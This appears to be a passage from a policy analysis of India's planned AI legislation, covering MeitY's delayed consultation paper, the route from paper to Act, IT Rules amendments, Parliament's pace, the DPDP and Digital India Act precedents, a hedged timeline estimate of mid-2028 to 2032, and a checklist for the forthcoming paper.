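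Parliament could give "defer" legal force in a new Act. The Constitution protects the right to carry on a business, subject to reasonable restrictions in the public interest, so companies would probably challenge a ban whose only purpose was to save jobs. A duty on large employers to assess and report the effects on their workers before automating would be easier to defend, and it would produce some of the evidence that AIGEG lacks. The government's economists similarly called for transparency reports and product registration to track how fast AI spreads.

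No official appears to have proposed a binding deferral. Aryan reported that Vaishnaw's October outline included skills, but until the consultation paper is published, it is unclear whether the planned law will deal with jobs.

Even a binding rule would not apply to many of the decisions that affect Indian jobs, because Indian call centres and IT companies do much of their work for foreign clients. If an American bank replaced its Indian call centre with a chatbot run in the United States, the jobs in India would disappear, but Indian law could hardly stop the bank.

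## Taking the law from consultation paper to Parliament

Rules on liability, testing or effects on jobs that bind every AI company would need an Act of Parliament, and the government has not yet published a draft. MeitY said in July 2026 that it would begin drafting. In October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, but the ministry had not published one by 6 December.

### From a consultation paper to a binding duty

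A government bill usually goes through the steps below. AIGEG could help at the beginning and the end, but it has no role in Parliament.

| Step | Who acts | What AIGEG could do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation paper | MeitY | Supply a study of legal gaps; agree on the main questions |
| Draft bill | MeitY and the law ministry's drafters | Recommend what the bill should contain |
| Review by other ministries | Every ministry the bill affects | Settle disagreements between its members' departments |
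| Cabinet approval | The Cabinet | Nothing as a group, though its chair would present the bill |
| Passage by both houses | Parliament | Nothing |
| Assent | The President | Nothing |
| Commencement | The government | Advise on which duties should start first |
| Detailed rules | Probably MeitY | Help fit the rules to those of sectoral regulators |

A consultation paper is optional. It normally describes a problem and some possible solutions and invites comments, whereas a draft bill contains the actual clauses. Some press coverage has not clearly distinguished the two. Aryan wrote in October of both a "draft consultation paper" and "draft regulations", and the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi said in a headline that month that a draft would come soon. A draft bill could come many months after the paper, because MeitY would still have to write it after reading the comments. Under a government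 policy from 2014, MeitY should then publish the draft bill too, for at least 30 days. It can skip this second consultation if it gives the Cabinet its reasons, and doing so would not make the Act invalid.

Other ministries comment before the Cabinet decides. The finance ministry would look at the effects on lenders and the cost of any new regulator, and the home affairs ministry would look at the effects on the police. AIGEG could settle some disputes early, but it could not replace the formal review because several of the affected ministries have no seat on it.

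The government can introduce an ordinary bill in either house. Either house can send the bill to a committee, which hears evidence and proposes changes. Each house must then pass the bill by a simple majority. The President signs it or returns it once for reconsideration, and must sign if Parliament passes it again.

Even then, the Act may not yet bind any company. If it required a lender to test its chatbot "in the manner prescribed", for example, the lender would have nothing to comply with until the government had brought that section into force and issued rules describing the test. A bill that leaves matters to rules must come with a memorandum explaining what it leaves, and reading that memorandum is often the quickest way to see how much of the law the government has yet to write.

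### Changing the IT Rules instead

MeitY can amend the IT Rules without a bill. It published draft rules on AI-generated content in October 2025, and the final version took effect four months later, on 20 February 2026, far sooner than an Act would have. But amendments can also be delayed. The draft on ministry advisories had a May deadline for comments, according to AZB & Partners, and was still not law in December.

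New rules could do a fair amount. MeitY could probably extend the labelling duties to text, or require intermediaries to keep records of serious AI failures. Several parts of the plan would still need an Act:

- a regulator with the power to inspect and fine AI developers;
- testing duties for developers that are not intermediaries;
- a right for the borrower in the earlier example to claim compensation from the developer whose model misquoted her loan;
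- any change to section 79 itself or to the IT Act's definition of an intermediary.

Anshu wrote in June that the planned risk framework is partly meant to give the central government legal authority to hold someone accountable when an AI tool breaks the rules. The IT Rules provide some of that authority, but only over intermediaries.

Courts can also strike down rules that exceed the government's powers, as the Bombay High Court did with the fact-checking amendment about a year and a half after MeitY made it. An Act is harder to challenge because it needs no authorisation from an earlier Act, though it must still comply with the Constitution.

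The government's one faster way to make law with the force of an Act is an ordinance, which the President can issue on the Cabinet's advice when Parliament is not in session. An ordinance lapses six weeks after Parliament reassembles unless Parliament approves it. No official seems to have suggested one for AI, and it would be a poor way to make complicated rules on liability, since companies would have to adapt to a law that might lapse within months.

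### The promised paper and the delay

Vaishnaw made his promise on 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). His wording suggests that MeitY had not finished the paper and perhaps had not started it, so a one-month timeline was ambitious.

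He called safety in the use of AI the most important subject. He also wanted the paper to cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, skills and "psychological disorders", by which he presumably meant harm to chatbot users' mental health. Officials had hardly mentioned that last subject in their earlier descriptions of the law. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) also reports that he said stakeholders would have to be brought on board.

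Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for dealing with these risks. This could mean that companies will have to pay for the harm they cause, or that they can design their own safeguards. The paper will need to be clearer, because a borrower who loses money would benefit from compensation but not necessarily from safeguards the company designed.

Two weeks later, on 23 October, he was firmer about the need for a law but less specific about when the consultation paper would appear. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports him saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, and that the paper would come in the "coming weeks". He was speaking at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He listed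 banking, insurance and manufacturing among the industries adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He also wanted the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

He did not explain which risk had crossed the threshold or when. The previous December, the government had told the upper house that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage. Explaining what had changed would help people judge whether the proposed duties fit the problem.

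The month ended in early November, and the consultation paper had not been published. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and protects bank payments, passwords and private messages.

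Three days earlier, Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* (2026) had described the cause of those concerns. After AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics, American cybersecurity agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. India's central bank, the RBI, has also responded by starting a committee called Q-SAFE to examine stronger protection for financial transactions, cryptocurrency assets and sensitive data, according to the Free Press Journal editorial *AI Threat* (2026).

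The encryption warnings probably did not cause MeitY to miss its original date, because the paper was due about four weeks before Hindustan Times reported them. They could be why the ministry held it back further. MeitY may want to rewrite the part on advanced models, for example by proposing that developers test whether a model can help people break encryption. That would be a good use of a few extra weeks. The rewrite would not affect most of the other subjects on Vaishnaw's list, since the questions about deepfakes and false loan quotes have not changed since October.

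Changes in advanced models also justify only a limited delay, because if MeitY waits for them to stop, it will never publish the consultation paper. A consultation paper is for asking questions, so the ministry could use it to ask what the law should do about encryption.

### Parliament's calendar

Parliament next meets from 21 to 30 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*. That is seven days, excluding the weekend and Christmas. In June, Anshu reported that an AI bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year. For that to happen, MeitY would have to finish a bill, get other ministries' views and take it to the Cabinet within about three weeks, almost certainly without a proper public consultation.

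The government did not have an AI bill ready in the summer either. None of the bills named in The Week's preview of the monsoon session, *From FCRA to Vande Mataram* (2026), concerned AI. But the official agenda does not reliably predict what Parliament will pass. The New Indian Express' *Parliament sees growing trend of bills introduced and passed in same session* (2026) found that six of the eleven bills passed in the session were not on the government's original list.

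That analysis uses data from PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit group that tracks Parliament. It shows that the current lower house usually deals with a bill quickly once the government introduces it.

| Lower house | Bills introduced | Passed by both houses in the same session |
|---|---|---|
| 16th (2014–2019) | 189 | 63 (33 per cent) |
| 17th (2019–2024) | 190 | 117 (62 per cent) |
| 18th (since 2024, to August 2026) | 64 | 34 (53 per cent) |

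Parliament passed bills faster in 2026. It passed five of the ten bills introduced in the budget session before that session ended, and by 13 August it had passed eleven of the twelve introduced in the monsoon session. On nine of the monsoon bills, only the minister in charge spoke, and seven passed in five minutes or less. Prasad (2026), in *Parliament Monsoon Session 2026 Recap*, counts twelve bills passed, one more than PRS, and agrees that most had little debate.

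Parliament is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of delay, unless it sends the bill to a committee. It did so with a bill to reorganise higher education regulation, and that committee had still not reported by late August. Parliament's usual speed also means members may have little chance to correct a badly drafted AI bill. Companies, researchers and consumer groups will probably have more influence on the law by commenting on MeitY's paper than by waiting for a debate.

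### Two precedents

The data protection law is the better guide to timing, because MeitY handled it and it began with a similar paper. The expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna published a white paper and invited comments before drafting a bill.

| Date | Stage | Months since the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | White paper | 0 |
| July 2018 | The committee's draft bill | 8 |
| December 2019 | The government introduces its first bill | 25 |
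| August 2022 | The government withdraws that bill | 57 |
| November 2022 | New draft bill | 60 |
| August 2023 | Parliament passes the DPDP Act | 69 |
| November 2025 | Final rules | 96 |
| May 2027 | Full effect | 114 |

A joint committee of both houses spent two years on the first bill and proposed 81 amendments to its 99 clauses. Vaishnaw, who was already IT minister, withdrew the bill and started again. The second attempt took nine months from draft to Act. But the government then needed 27 months to issue the final rules, and gave companies another 18 to comply with most of them.

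The Digital India Act is a less encouraging precedent. MeitY's blueprint for it appeared around April 2023, according to Mohanty and Sahu. Singh (2025), in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*, still described the Act as stalled in December 2025. As of December 2026, more than three and a half years after the blueprint, MeitY does not appear to have published a draft bill.

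The reasons are not entirely clear. Data protection may have taken up much of the ministry's time, and MeitY dealt with some of the same problems by amending the IT Rules. That could happen again, as each new rule on deepfakes or chatbots would make an AI Act seem a little less urgent, even if the rule did nothing about liability. MeitY also has a lot of other work. Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law & Policy 2026* expected AI, online gaming, data protection and deep tech to be the main areas of technology regulation in 2026, and MeitY is responsible for much of this.

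### A cautious estimate

Suppose MeitY publishes its consultation paper in January 2027. The data protection committee took eight months to get from its paper to a draft bill, and the government's second attempt took nine months to get from a draft to an Act. At that pace, Parliament would pass an AI Act in June 2028, 17 months after the paper. If the AI law took 69 months, as the data protection law did, Parliament would pass it in October 2032.

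That gives a range of mid-2028 to late 2032 for the Act. The first half looks more likely, because the minister has publicly committed himself to a law and has been through a failed first attempt. The government also has a reason to finish before the general election due by mid-2029, because a bill pending in the lower house lapses when the house is dissolved.

The main duties could start years after the President signs the Act. If they followed the DPDP Act's 45-month timeline, they would apply in full between March 2032 and July 2036. A narrower AI Act could take less time, since Parliament could write the most important duties into the Act itself and give companies a year to comply.

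This range is little more than an informed guess because it rests on one completed law. That law, the privacy law, faced unusual difficulties, including a pandemic and a long dispute over exemptions for the state. The range also leaves out the possibility that the government announces a law and then produces nothing, as it did with the Digital India Act. An AI law could also pass much sooner than estimated. In August 2025, Parliament passed MeitY's bill banning online money games within two days of its introduction, and the President signed it the next day. If an advanced model caused a serious incident in India, the government might push through an AI bill just as quickly.

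In July, Krishnan said the ministry could prepare a draft but that he could not comment on when a law would come out, The Pioneer reported. He was right to be cautious, because officials do not control the Cabinet's priorities or Parliament's timetable.

### What to check when the paper appears

The details of the paper will be much more informative than its headings. These are the main things to look for:

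- Does MeitY propose a new Act, amendments to the IT Act or only new rules? Rules alone would probably leave out most model developers.
- Are there draft clauses? If not, a draft bill and probably a second consultation should follow, and the paper should give a date for them.
- Who is covered? The definitions should show whether the law applies to a lender that rents a model, a foreign developer with no Indian office, and a welfare department.
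- Does a chatbot company have safe harbour for its own answers? A statement that this "depends on the service" would only repeat what the government told Parliament in July.
- Who pays an injured customer first, and can that company recover the money from the others? A promise of "shared responsibility" does not answer this.
- Who enforces the law? A new duty will mean little if MeitY does not name a body that can investigate companies and penalise them, or give companies a way to appeal.
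- What must developers of the most advanced models do before release? Since MeitY blamed such models for the delay, this part should contain something more definite than the October speeches did.
- How much does MeitY want to leave to later rules? The more it leaves, the less Parliament will decide and the longer companies may have to wait for their exact duties.
- Does the paper deal with job losses, or only with training? Vaishnaw has mentioned skills, but retraining programmes do not need an Act.

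A published gap study, or even a paragraph on AIGEG's advice, would be the first public evidence that the group had done the work MeitY gave it in April.

The government may extend the deadline for comments. MeitY gave the public an extra month to comment on the draft AI Governance Guidelines, until 27 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation*. The department responsible for copyright also added 30 days to its consultation on AI training, as CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy* reports. But neither extension was guaranteed, so it is safer for anyone who wants to influence the law to plan for the first deadline.
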